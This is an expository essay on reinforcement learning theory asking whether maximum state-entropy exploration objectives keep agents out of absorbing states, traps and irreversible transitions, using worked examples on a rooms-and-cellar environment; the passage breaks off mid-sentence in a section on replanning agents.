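# Whether maximum state-entropy objectives already avoid absorbing and irreversible states

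## State entropy, absorbing states and one-way changes

A maximum state-entropy agent is a learning program whose only objective is to spread its time as evenly as possible over all the states it can reach. An agent stuck in one state visits no others, so this objective may already keep the agent out of states it can never leave. If it doesn't, designers have to add a separate instruction to avoid them.

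The objective comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by acting in an environment and, usually, collecting a numerical reward. Often there is no reward yet, as when a laboratory has a robot and a room full of objects but hasn't decided what the robot should do. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) asked what an agent could usefully learn in that situation. Their main example was a way of behaving that visits the environment's states as uniformly as possible, and they gave an algorithm that provably gets close to it.

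Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, describe two uses for such behaviour. It can serve as a starting point for training once a task is specified. It also helps when only a few states carry reward, because an agent that covers the environment evenly is much more likely to reach one than an agent that moves aimlessly. Newer work has the same purpose. *SEMDICE* (2025) aims at agents that adapt quickly to reward functions unknown in advance. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, add data collection, where a later task uses the experience recorded during exploration. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) considers a stricter case, in which nobody can label the stored data with rewards afterwards, so only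 the learned behaviour carries over.

### The agent, its runs and its occupancy

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over start states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The full definition also includes a reward function, which work on state entropy leaves out. A state describes the whole situation, so for a robot arm at a table it includes the angles of the arm's joints and the position of every object on the table.

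A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It can depend on the current state alone or on everything that has happened so far. A run is one uninterrupted sequence of states from a start state (also called a "trajectory", "trial" or "episode"). One policy can produce many runs, since the start, the transitions and the choice of action may all be random. The policy's occupancy, written $d$, is the share of time it spends in each state across all its possible runs. The shares $d(s)$ add up to one.

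Shannon entropy turns the evenness of these shares into a single number:

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\,\log d(s)$$

A state with share zero contributes nothing to the sum. With three states and natural logarithms, an agent that divides its time equally has an entropy of $\log 3 \approx 1.099$, the maximum for three states. Shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 lower the entropy only slightly, to 1.040. Shares of 98%, 1% and 1% give 0.112, and an agent that spends all its time in one state has an entropy of zero. The exponential of the entropy can be read as an effective number of states, which is 3 for the equal split, 2.83 for the second agent, 1.12 for the third and 1 for the last. With $n$ states the maximum entropy is $\log n$, so an environment with more reachable states allows a higher entropy.

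State entropy depends only on where the agent spends its time. Adamczyk and colleagues instead take the entropy over pairs of states and actions, which rewards trying every action in every state as well as visiting the state. Path entropy, the entropy of whole sequences of states and actions, differs from both because it adds up the uncertainty at each step.

### Three ways of weighting time

"Share of time" is still ambiguous, because it depends on how much each time step counts. Let $d_t(s)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$, starting from $t = 0$. Mutti and colleagues list three weightings in use.

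With a finite horizon, the run stops after $T$ steps and every step counts equally:

$$d_T(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d_t(s)$$

With discounting, the run goes on for ever but later steps count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how fast the weights shrink, and this is the form that Hazan and colleagues use:

$$d_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d_t(s)$$

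Their definition starts the sum at $t = 1$, but the weights add up to one only if it starts at $t = 0$, which also fits their closed formula for the occupancy. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the first step has 1% of the total weight and the first hundred steps together have 63%. Adamczyk and colleagues say that a discount factor imposes a timescale of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. They take this as a reason not to discount in exploration at all, since an agent should also visit states that are further away.

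They prefer the long-run average, which lets the horizon grow without limit:

$$d_{\text{avg}}(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d_t(s)$$

Any finite stretch at the start of the run has no effect on the long-run average. Some authors instead use the stationary distribution, which is the distribution $d_t$ settles to. The average is slightly more general because it can exist even when $d_t$ never settles. For example, if an agent alternates forever between two states, the average gives each state probability one half.

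These weightings can give very different entropies for the same behaviour. Suppose an agent spends its first ten steps in state A, then moves to state B and stays there. With a horizon of 20 steps, A and B each get half the weight, and the entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the maximum for two states. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, A gets a share of $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.651$ and the entropy is 0.647. In the long-run average, B gets all the weight and the entropy is zero.

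### Entropy within a run and entropy over all runs

There is a second ambiguity, and it concerns the point at which the averaging over runs happens. Let $\hat d$ stand for the time shares within one particular run, under whichever weighting applies. Pooled entropy averages these shares over all possible runs first and then takes the entropy of the result. Per-run entropy takes the entropy of each run separately and averages the entropies afterwards:

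$$H_{\text{pooled}} = H\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat d\,]\big), \qquad H_{\text{per-run}} = \mathbb{E}\big[H(\hat d\,)\big]$$

Since $\mathbb{E}[\hat d\,]$ is the occupancy $d$, pooled entropy is the quantity that Hazan and colleagues maximise. Mutti and colleagues proposed the per-run form for a finite horizon. The two can differ for the same policy, and *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that this also happens under discounting and in the long-run average. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025), by the same researchers, presents a planning method for agents evaluated on a single run.

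Entropy within a single run is easy to confuse with entropy pooled over runs. *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (Jain, Lehnert and colleagues, 2023) has the stated aim of even coverage within a single run, illustrated by a path that visits every cell of a 4×4 grid once. But its formal objective is the entropy of an average over runs, which is the pooled form.

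### Absorbing states, traps and irreversible moves

An absorbing state is a state that the agent can never leave, whatever it does. A drone that has crashed and broken its rotors is in one. The run does not stop there: time goes on, and every further step adds to the share of the absorbing state. (Usage varies here. The grid experiments of Adamczyk and colleagues have "absorbing" cells that send the agent back to its start, and in the sense just given those cells are not absorbing.)

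A trap is an absorbing state, or a set of states that the agent can never leave and that is small compared with the set it could reach before. For example, a wheeled robot that has fallen into a pit may still be able to drive around on the floor, so no single position is absorbing, but the robot can never leave the pit. Capture means entering a trap.

An irreversible transition is a move after which the agent can never get back to the earlier state. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard physical example, in which a robot arm pushes an object off the table and no movement of the arm can restore the earlier state until a person picks the object up. The paper applies the word to states instead of moves, and calls a state irreversible if it lies outside the connected part of the environment in which the agent starts.

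Every capture involves an irreversible transition, since an agent that could return to where it was before would not be in a trap. But an irreversible transition does not always lead into a trap. Once the object is on the floor, the robot arm can no longer reach any state in which the object lies on the table, but it can still take up every position it could before, and it can move back and forth among a large set of states indefinitely. A move is irreversible if the agent cannot return to the earlier state, but whether it leads into a trap depends on how much the agent can still reach afterwards, which can be a single state, about as much as before, or far more.

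A one-way door is an irreversible transition from the region where the agent starts into a separate region. For example, a boat that goes over a waterfall into a lake can sail anywhere on the lake but can't return to the river above. A one-way expansion is an irreversible change after which the agent keeps its old range of action and can also reach new states. For example, a robot that knocks down a partition it can't rebuild can still drive around its old room, as well as the room next door.

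Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that there are no absorbing states or irreversible changes. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) describe the common assumption that a process is ergodic, by which they mean that from every state some policy reaches every other state with probability 1. An agent in such a process can recover from any mistake. Adamczyk and colleagues make a similar assumption (irreducible dynamics) for their exploration method. Under these assumptions a state-entropy agent has no traps to avoid, so whether it would avoid them is only a meaningful question when the assumptions are dropped.

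### The running example

Most of the calculations need only one small process. It has $N$ ordinary states, which form the starting region, and the run is equally likely to begin in any of them. From each of these states, the agent can move to any other in one step or stay where it is.

In every state of the starting region, the agent has one more action, the one-way door, which moves it to a uniformly random state in a separate region of $M$ states. In the second region, as in the first, the agent can stay where it is or move to any other state in that region in one step. No action leads back to the starting region. The agent goes through the door only if its policy picks that action.

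In a simple example, ten rooms have doors between all of them, and each room has a chute that drops into a cellar of $M$ states. With $M = 1$, the cellar is a single absorbing state. With $M$ above 1 but well below $N$, it is a trap of several states, and with $M$ larger than $N$, it is larger than the starting region. The chute is not a one-way expansion in any of these cases, because an agent that takes it can't return to any of the starting rooms.

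An agent that never uses the door and picks its next room uniformly at random is in each of the $N$ rooms with probability $1/N$ at every step. Its pooled entropy is therefore $\log N$ under all three weightings of time, or 2.303 for $N = 10$. Adding a cellar of one state makes eleven states, and an even spread over them would have a higher entropy of $\log 11 \approx 2.398$. To achieve that spread, an agent would have to spend exactly one eleventh of its time in the cellar, which it can never leave.

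## The argument that a trap lowers entropy, and where it holds

The argument that a state-entropy objective already keeps agents out of traps runs as follows:

1. After capture, the agent visits only the states in the trap.
2. As the run continues, its time shares concentrate on those states.
3. Shares concentrated on a few states have a low entropy.
4. A policy that maximises entropy therefore stays out of the trap.

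Suppose an agent divides 1,000 steps evenly among the ten rooms and then falls into a cellar with a single state. When it falls, the entropy of its run is $\log 10 \approx 2.303$. The entropy rises briefly because the cellar is an eleventh state, which matters for agents with a deadline. After that it only decreases, to 1.844 at step 2,000, 0.555 at step 10,000 and 0.010 at step one million.

No published paper appears to make this argument in full for state entropy. The closest is a lemma by Mutti and colleagues about how much entropy an agent that maximises per-run entropy can lose through a single wrong action. They construct the worst possible environment, in which a wrong action permanently traps the agent in whichever state it has visited most so far in the run, so every further step makes its visits more uneven across states. If the mistake comes at the first step, the agent spends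 the whole run in its start state and the final entropy is zero. The lemma covers the step from capture to low entropy, but it doesn't establish that a maximiser avoids traps, because it assumes that the action leading to capture is the wrong one.

Two other papers come close to making this claim. In a grid experiment by Adamczyk and colleagues, the agent has to avoid a cliff to keep exploring, but the cliff is made of the paper's resetting cells and isn't a trap. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) says that agents naturally avoid absorbing "death" states, but its objective is path entropy, which behaves differently from state entropy.

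### A proof for per-run entropy and unlimited time

The argument is correct in at least one case, as a short calculation on the running example shows. Suppose the cellar has one state ($M = 1$), time is unlimited, every step counts equally, and we measure per-run entropy. Let $p$ be the probability that a run ever enters the cellar, which depends on the policy and is 0 for an agent that never uses the door.

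A captured run spends a finite number $K$ of steps in the rooms before the fall. After $T$ steps, the rooms' combined share is $K/T$, which tends to 0 as $T$ grows, while the cellar's share tends to 1. Entropy changes continuously with the shares, so the run's long-run entropy is 0 for any $K$.

A run that never enters the cellar visits only the $N$ rooms, so its entropy is at most $\log N$. Averaging over runs gives

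$$H_{\text{per-run}} \;\le\; p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\log N = (1-p)\log N.$$

The bound is exact for an agent that decides at the start, with probability $p$, to go through the door, and otherwise moves among the rooms uniformly at random forever. With $p = 0$ it scores $\log N$. Every policy with a positive $p$ scores less, so a maximiser has zero probability of capture.

With ten rooms, each percentage point of capture probability lowers the entropy by about 0.023, from a maximum of 2.303. This reduction is proportional to the probability, as in the bound that Mutti and colleagues derive from their worst case. In that bound, the loss is at most the probability of the wrong action multiplied by the gap between the best and worst final entropy.

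The proof extends to a cellar of several states. After capture the agent can still spread its time over the $M$ states there, so a captured run scores at most $\log M$ instead of 0. The bound becomes $p\log M + (1-p)\log N$, which is largest at $p = 0$ when $M < N$. With three cellar states and ten rooms, for example, capture lowers the best possible score of a run from 2.303 to 1.099.

The proof doesn't carry over to pooled entropy, which gives a different verdict.

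### When staying out of the trap has a price

In the running example, the agent loses nothing by ignoring the door. The result changes if the agent must risk capture to reach somewhere worth exploring.

Suppose the ten rooms lie on one side of a ravine and a hundred rooms lie on the other. A bridge connects them, and on each crossing the agent falls into the ravine, which is absorbing, with probability $q$. An agent that keeps crossing forever is certain to fall eventually and scores 0. The choice is therefore between never crossing, which scores $\log 10 \approx 2.303$, and crossing once and staying on the far side, which scores $(1-q)\log 100 \approx 4.605\,(1-q)$.

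Crossing is better whenever $q$ is below 50%, so a maximiser of per-run entropy would accept a 49% chance of permanent capture in return for ten times as many rooms. If the far side has only twenty rooms, the limit is about 23%. In general, the limit is $1 - \log N/\log N'$, where $N'$ is the number of rooms on the far side. So even with unlimited time and per-run entropy, the objective doesn't rule out capture. Capture loses a finite amount of entropy, $\log N'$, and the agent weighs that loss against the gain from crossing.

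This limits the proof, because safe policies must exist and also be able to reach the highest entropy available, as they can in the running example.

### When every policy risks capture

Now suppose that at each step, in any room, the agent falls into the cellar with probability at least $c > 0$, whatever it does. The probability that it is still free after $t$ steps is at most $(1-c)^t$, which tends to 0. Under every policy, the agent eventually falls in with probability 1, so the long-run entropy is always 0.

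A careful agent that runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step stays free for 10,000 steps on average. A reckless agent takes the door at the first opportunity and is in the cellar one step later. Both score 0. The objective therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid capture, and no reason to delay it either. (With a finite horizon or discounting, the steps before capture keep some weight.)

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a three-state environment that has the same feature in its most extreme form, since every action leads to absorption. The paper shows that every policy maximising discounted, pooled state entropy moves to a random absorbing state and stays there. Its point is that the agent passes up an action that would have told it something about its environment. The example isn't evidence that state-entropy agents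 seek out traps, because the agent had no way to avoid one.

Unavoidable risk is also more common than it may seem, because randomness in the policy is enough to produce it. Suppose the agent in the running example takes the door with a probability of one in a billion at every step. Given infinite time, it is certain to take the door eventually, so it scores 0, the same as an agent that takes the door immediately. Only an agent that never takes the door can score $\log N$. Many learning methods keep a small probability on every action so that the agent keeps exploring. If that probability has a fixed lower limit, every policy the method considers scores 0 in the running example, and the objective can't rank them, even though a safe policy outside that set scores $\log N$.

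Physical machines have the same problem even with a deterministic policy. A drone's rotor can fail on any flight, however carefully the drone flies. If a broken drone stays broken, all ways of flying it have the same long-run entropy. The proof assumes unlimited time, so that the steps before capture don't count, and a policy that never leads to capture, which few machines that run forever would have.

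### A state that is almost absorbing

Real traps are often not quite permanent. A robot that has tipped onto its back may right itself once in a thousand attempts. We can model this by having the agent in the cellar return to a random room with probability $e$ per step and otherwise stay. For small $e$ the cellar is almost absorbing, so we might expect the agent to be almost as cautious about it as about a permanent trap.

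With any positive $e$, however, an even spread over all $N+1$ states becomes possible. The agent has to enter the cellar as often as it leaves. If it takes the door with probability $q$ per step while in the rooms, this balance requires

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,q = \frac{1}{N+1}\,e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{e}{N}.$$

The optimal agent therefore enters with probability $e/N$ per step and spends a share of $1/(N+1)$ of all its time in the cellar. For $N = 99$ and $e = 0.001$, this means one stay of about 1,000 steps after every 99,000 steps in the rooms. A smaller $e$ makes the stays longer and rarer but leaves the share unchanged:

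| Chance of leaving per step ($e$) | Average stay in the cellar | Average time in the rooms between stays | Share of time in the cellar | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 990 steps | 1% | 4.605 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 99,000 steps | 1% | 4.605 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million steps | 99 million steps | 1% | 4.605 |
| 0 | for ever | (never enters) | 0% | 4.595 |

At one step per second and $e = 10^{-9}$, an average stay in the trap would last about 32 years. The agent would still enter it about once every 3,100 years. The share drops to zero only when $e = 0$.

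The reason is that the entropy depends on the shares and not on how the agent produces them. If the cellar has a share $x$ and the rooms split the rest evenly, then a small increase in $x$ raises the entropy at a rate of

$$\log\frac{1-x}{N x}.$$

This rate doesn't depend on $e$, so for a given $x$ the incentive to visit a state is the same however hard the state is to leave. The difficulty of leaving affects only how often the agent needs to enter. The rate is positive until $x$ reaches $1/(N+1)$, and it grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero, so the incentive is strongest when the agent has spent almost no time in the state.

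The total gain from entering the cellar is small, though. An agent that never enters it scores $\log 99 \approx 4.595$ instead of $\log 100 \approx 4.605$, a loss of about 0.2%. An agent that maximises entropy only approximately could well stay out, but because of its imprecision rather than the objective.

The long-run average also hides how long the agent has to wait for its shares to even out. Tarbouriech and Lazaric (2019), in *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give a bound on this. After $n$ steps, the expected share of visits to any state differs from its long-run share by at most

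$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\eta_{\min}}\;g\,n},$$

where $\eta_{\min}$ is the smallest long-run share of any state and $g$ is the spectral gap, a number that measures how quickly the process forgets where it started. If the agent picks its next room uniformly at random whenever it doesn't take the door, the gap is $e(N+1)/N$. For $N = 99$ and $e = 0.001$, the bound guarantees an accuracy of 0.001 after about 5 million steps. For $e = 10^{-6}$ it takes about 5 billion. So the optimal policy for a nearly absorbing state is optimal only for an agent that really does have that much time.

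This is probably a more serious problem than unavoidable risk for anyone hoping to rely on the argument. The proof gives complete avoidance at $e = 0$ and no caution at any other value, however small. An agent also can't confirm that $e = 0$ from any finite amount of observation, because a million steps in the cellar without an escape don't rule out an $e$ of one in a billion.

### Long-run theory mostly assumes traps away

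Most of the theory on long-run averages can't give a general answer, because its assumptions rule out any trap that an agent could avoid.

*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) lists four standard classes of environment, each containing the one before. They differ in what happens under stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. The last column of the table follows from the definitions if the environment has other states besides the absorbing one.

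| Class | Condition | What it implies for an absorbing state |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Under every stationary policy, the agent keeps coming back to every state, and not in a fixed rhythm | There can't be one |
| Unichain | Each stationary policy has a single set of states in which all its runs end up | Every policy ends there |
| Weakly communicating | The agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy | Every policy ends there |
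| Multichain | No restriction | The agent may be able to avoid it |

In a weakly communicating environment, the agent can get from any state to any other, except for some states that every policy eventually leaves. An absorbing state can't be one of these exceptions, because the agent never leaves it. But the agent also can't get from it to any other state, so all the other states must be exceptions. Every policy therefore ends in the absorbing state. The same reasoning applies to a trap of several states.

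An avoidable trap is therefore possible only in the widest class. The running example belongs to that class because an agent can stay in the rooms forever but can never return from the cellar. The ergodic condition would exclude the ten rooms even without a cellar, since an agent that always stays in one room never sees the other nine.

Rojas and Lee (2025), in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, explain the practical reasons for these assumptions. Researchers evaluating a fixed policy typically assume a unichain environment, because the long-run distribution over states then doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Researchers looking for the best policy typically assume that the agent can get from every state to every other, because then the best achievable average doesn't depend on the start either. A trap removes this independence. In the running example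 with one cellar state, an agent that starts in a room can reach an entropy of $\log N$, but an agent that starts in the cellar gets 0.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) makes the strictest assumption, that the environment is ergodic, and describes it as common in the literature. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) relaxes this to the unichain condition, which allows states that the agent visits for a while and then never again. The environment can then have an absorbing state, but only if every policy ends up in it. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) states that in an aperiodic unichain process, the distribution over states converges geometrically to the same limit from every start. If the process has an absorbing state, that limit puts all the weight on it, so the limiting state entropy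 is 0 under every policy.

The work on entropy itself also rules out traps by assumption. *A Value-Based Approach to Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026), the journal version of their exploration method, assumes throughout that the dynamics are deterministic, aperiodic (free of a fixed rhythm) and irreducible (every state leads to every other). The convergence proof uses this directly, because it needs a number of steps $m$ after which the agent has a positive probability of having moved from any state and action to any other. No such $m$ exists if there is a true absorbing state, since the probability of leaving it is zero after any number of steps. The method also keeps a positive probability on every action that its initial policy allows. This is harmless where there are no traps, but in the running example such a policy would be certain to fall into the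 cellar.

Tarbouriech and Lazaric assume that every stationary policy gives an ergodic process. Their agent has to estimate a noisy quantity in each state, such as the pollution at different sites, and they note that the problem is related to state entropy when all states are equally noisy. They say in their conclusion that it is unclear whether the assumption is necessary. But a true absorbing state would cause trouble for their own objective, a long-run loss that adds up, over all states, the noise in a state divided by the share of time the agent spends there. In the running example this loss is infinite for every policy, since an agent that stays in the rooms gives the cellar a share of zero and an agent that enters the cellar gives the rooms a share of zero. Entropy stays finite, because a state with a share of zero adds nothing to it.

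Cheung (2019), in *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes*, studies a more general setting that has maximum entropy exploration as one application. In that setting, the runs of a single stationary policy may end up in any of several separate sets of states. This can happen even in an environment without traps. In the ten rooms without a cellar, the policy of always staying put has ten such sets, and the agent could leave any of them by changing its policy. Cheung studies how an agent should switch between actions to balance its time, and finds that policies depending only on the current state are in general not the best.

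Moldovan and Abbeel address the assumption in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). They observe that guarantees for exploration methods tend to require that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which most physical systems don't allow because they would break before the agent had explored much. To keep the agent safe, they add a constraint, separate from the exploration objective, that lets it explore only in ways that leave it a route back with high enough probability.

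## Finite horizons and discounting

The proof that an agent stays out of a trap assumes unlimited time. Real runs are finite, and most state-entropy methods use either a fixed horizon or discounting. In *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli use horizons of 400 to 1,200 steps on a grid, a simulated car and simulated robots. They assume that every policy gives an ergodic process, and say this lets them exclude dangerous states. Their results therefore don't show how an agent with a finite horizon treats a trap, but a short calculation on the running example does.

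### A deadline postpones capture

Suppose the run lasts $T$ steps. The highest possible entropy is $\log(N+M)$, which requires equal time in all $N$ rooms and all $M$ cellar states. Since the agent can't come back from the cellar, all of its time there has to come at the end. If it spends the first $\tau$ steps in the rooms and the rest in the cellar, the shares are equal when

$$\frac{\tau}{N} = \frac{T-\tau}{M}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau = T\,\frac{N}{N+M}.$$

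With 99 rooms, a one-state cellar and $T = 1{,}000$, the agent visits every room ten times in the first 990 steps and spends the last 10 in the cellar. All 100 states then have ten visits each, so the entropy is exactly $\log 100 \approx 4.605$. An agent that stays out of the cellar can't score more than $\log 99 \approx 4.595$.

So the trap is one more state to cover, and the agent loses the least coverage of other states by entering it at the end of the run. The share of time in the cellar is 1% for any horizon $T$, so an agent with a year to explore would enter it about three and a half days before the end. (If $M$ is large compared with $N$, the same formula has the agent leave the rooms early in the run.) With per-run entropy, even a very long run differs from an endless one, because the agent enters the cellar in every run of a trillion steps but never in an endless run.

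Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes the same jump for ordinary rewards. In his example, the agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows slightly with each step it waits. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps does best to collect at step $m$, but an agent with an infinite lifetime waits forever and gets nothing. Hutter sums this up as "Immortal agents are lazy" and regards it as a defect. But if the postponed action is walking into a trap, postponing it forever keeps the agent safe, and a finite lifetime removes that protection.

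Trained agents can learn to take irreversible actions just before a deadline. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in a fixed time. When the robot's input included the time remaining, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end, in what they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. The reward was for distance, so this isn't evidence about state entropy.

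Very short runs are an exception. If $T$ is at most $N$, the agent can visit a different room at every step, and its per-run entropy is then $\log T$, the maximum for $T$ steps. It gets the same score if it visits $T-1$ different rooms and spends the last step in the cellar, so it has no reason to prefer either. Once $T$ is at least $N+1$, every maximiser of per-run entropy enters the cellar in every run. With 99 rooms and 100 steps, for example, an agent that stays out of the cellar has to visit some room twice and scores 4.591, while an agent that enters the cellar for its last step scores 4.605.

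Pooled entropy has no such tie. With 99 rooms and only 50 steps, an agent that takes the door for the last step in half its runs occupies each of the 100 states exactly 1% of the time. It therefore scores $\log 100$, more than any agent that stays out.

### Discounting as a deadline at an unknown time

With discounting the run has no last step, but late steps have so little weight that the result is similar. In the discounted occupancy of Hazan and colleagues, all the steps from $\tau$ onwards have a combined weight of

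$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=\tau}^{\infty}\gamma^t = \gamma^\tau.$$

If the agent enters the cellar at step $\tau$ and stays there for ever, $\gamma^\tau$ is therefore the cellar's share. An even spread over all the states requires

$$\gamma^\tau = \frac{M}{N+M}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau = \frac{\log\big((N+M)/M\big)}{\log(1/\gamma)}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, 99 rooms and one cellar state, $\tau$ is about 458 steps. Since $\tau$ must be a whole number, the agent has to vary its entry time slightly to hit 1% exactly. The calculation is for pooled entropy, but per-run entropy gives nearly the same answer, because an agent that remembers its visits and always moves to the room with the largest shortfall can spread its discounted time almost evenly within a single run.

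To enter at step 458, an agent must know the current time step. Pardo and colleagues give a small example in which hiding the time from the agent keeps it out of a trap. The agent starts in state A and earns a reward of 1 for jumping to state B, but B has no exit and gives a reward of -1 at every further step. If the agent knows the time, it should jump at the last moment, but otherwise it does best to stay in A, because on average it would jump too early.

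A state-entropy agent without a clock still enters the trap. Hazan and colleagues cite a standard result that for any policy there is a stationary one with the same discounted occupancy. To construct it, we divide the weight of each action in a state by the weight of the state. The policy with the clock takes the door at step $\tau - 1$, which has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\tau-1}$, and the rooms together have weight $1-\gamma^\tau$. The stationary policy therefore takes the door at every step with probability

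$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\tau-1}}{1-\gamma^{\tau}} = \frac{(1-\gamma)M}{\gamma N}.$$

In the example this probability is one in 9,801, so the agent enters the absorbing state after 9,801 steps on average and is certain to enter eventually. It has the same occupancy as the agent with the clock, even though it stays out of the absorbing state more than twenty times as long on average.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Timescale $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Entry step with a clock | Average wait without a clock |
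|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 44 | 891 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 458 | 9,801 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 4,603 | 98,901 steps |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 46,049 | 989,901 steps |

Raising $\gamma$ delays entry into the absorbing state roughly in proportion to the timescale, but no value below 1 prevents it. In the three-state environment of Viteri and colleagues, where every action leads to absorption, raising $\gamma$ towards 1 also doesn't remove the maximising policies' defect, because those policies are the same for every $\gamma$ below 1.

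How bad this is depends on what the discount factor stands for. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that one can justify discounting by assuming that the agent dies with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. Santos and colleagues also connect discounting with agents whose lifetime is uncertain or infinite. Under Lattimore and Hutter's assumption, the run ends after step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which equals the weight of step $t$. The discounted share of a state is then the probability that the agent is in that state when the run ends.

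An agent with the highest discounted entropy is therefore equally likely to be in any of the 100 states at the end. Because it can't leave the cellar, it ends there whenever it has fallen in. So exactly 1% of runs end in capture, or $M/(N+M)$ in general, whatever the discount factor. The agent with the clock gets this result because only about 1% of runs last as long as 458 steps.

If $\gamma$ is just a setting in the training software and the machine keeps running, the same policy will certainly end in the trap. A robot that takes one step per second and follows the policy with the clock would be trapped in less than eight minutes and would stay there. The objective gives only 1% of its total weight to everything after that point.

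Other ways of discounting don't help either. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* observes that every damping of future rewards introduces a timescale, and considers weights that shrink as a power of time, so that the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter analyses one example that gives step $k$ the weight $1/(k(k+1))$, counting from $k = 1$. The steps from $k$ onwards then have a combined weight of $1/k$, so a maximiser of pooled entropy with 99 rooms could enter the cellar at step 100. In general, if the weights over the steps of a run add up to one, the remaining weight falls to about $M/(N+M)$ at some step, and an agent with a clock can enter the cellar then. The long-run average avoids this only because it doesn't assign weights to individual steps.

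### How much the agent gains by entering

The gain from entering is small if the trap is small. It is the difference between the two maximum entropies,

$$\log(N+M) - \log N = \log\frac{N+M}{N}.$$

With one cellar state and 99 rooms, this is $\log(100/99)$, or about 0.01 nats (the nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). With ten rooms it is 0.095, and with a million it is one millionth. In the run of 1,000 steps, the first of the ten steps in the cellar brings about a third of the gain.

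The gain also depends little on when the agent enters the trap. An agent that enters at about step 973, rather than the ideal 990, scores roughly the same as one that never enters. An approximate maximiser may therefore stay out, or it may spend almost three times the ideal period in the trap.

A defender of the original argument can reply that such a weak incentive hardly matters because a small penalty would cancel it, which is right for per-run entropy. If the designer subtracts 0.02 nats from the score of every run that enters the cellar, a captured run scores at most 4.585 nats and the agent stays out.

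For pooled entropy a penalty works much less well. Suppose the designer subtracts $\lambda$ times the cellar's share $x$ from the entropy. With one cellar state, the best share satisfies

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{e^{-\lambda}}{N},$$

which is never zero, since no fixed penalty outweighs the unlimited incentive to visit a state whose share is close to zero. With 99 rooms and $\lambda = 0.05$, the share only falls from 1% to 0.95%. Getting it down to one in a million takes $\lambda \approx 9.2$. And in both cases the designer has to know which states are traps in order to penalise them, which is the separate instruction that the state-entropy objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

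The delay is also useful. A robot that breaks at step 990 of 1,000 has already collected 99% of its data, and until then its operators can stop the run or change the objective. Breaking that late may not matter if each run is a simulation, but if there is only one robot, the designers lose it, even though their survey is nearly complete.

### Agents that replan

So far the agent has made one plan and kept to it. Many planning agents instead look a fixed number of steps ahead, take the first step of the best plan, and then plan again over a full new horizon. With 99 rooms, one cellar state and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the agent first plans to enter the cellar in 990 steps. Each time it plans again, the new plan is also to enter in 990 steps, so it never enters.

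Lattimore and Hutter give an example of this for rewards. An agent with a horizon of two steps can collect a reward now or move on and collect a slightly larger one at the next step. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. They show that a fixed lifetime doesn't cause such changes of plan, and that among discount schemes that restart at each step, only geometric discounting (constant $\gamma$) avoids them in every environment. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation (2017)* demonstrated similar procrastination in a working planning agent under hyperbolic discounting, where the weights shrink quickly at first and slowly later.

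Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious cases of procrastination seem rare among game-playing programs, because few games reward waiting in this way. A small trap always rewards waiting, so we should expect procrastination here. It is also a much better safeguard than a long horizon, since it can keep the agent out of the trap indefinitely. But it depends on details of the planner that have nothing to do with safety.

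One such detail is memory. Suppose that the agent looks $H$ steps ahead but maximises the entropy of all its visits, including those it has already made. After $t$ steps in the rooms, the ideal time in the cellar is a fraction $M/(N+M)$ of the total $t+H$. This ideal grows as the agent gets older, and it reaches the whole planning horizon when

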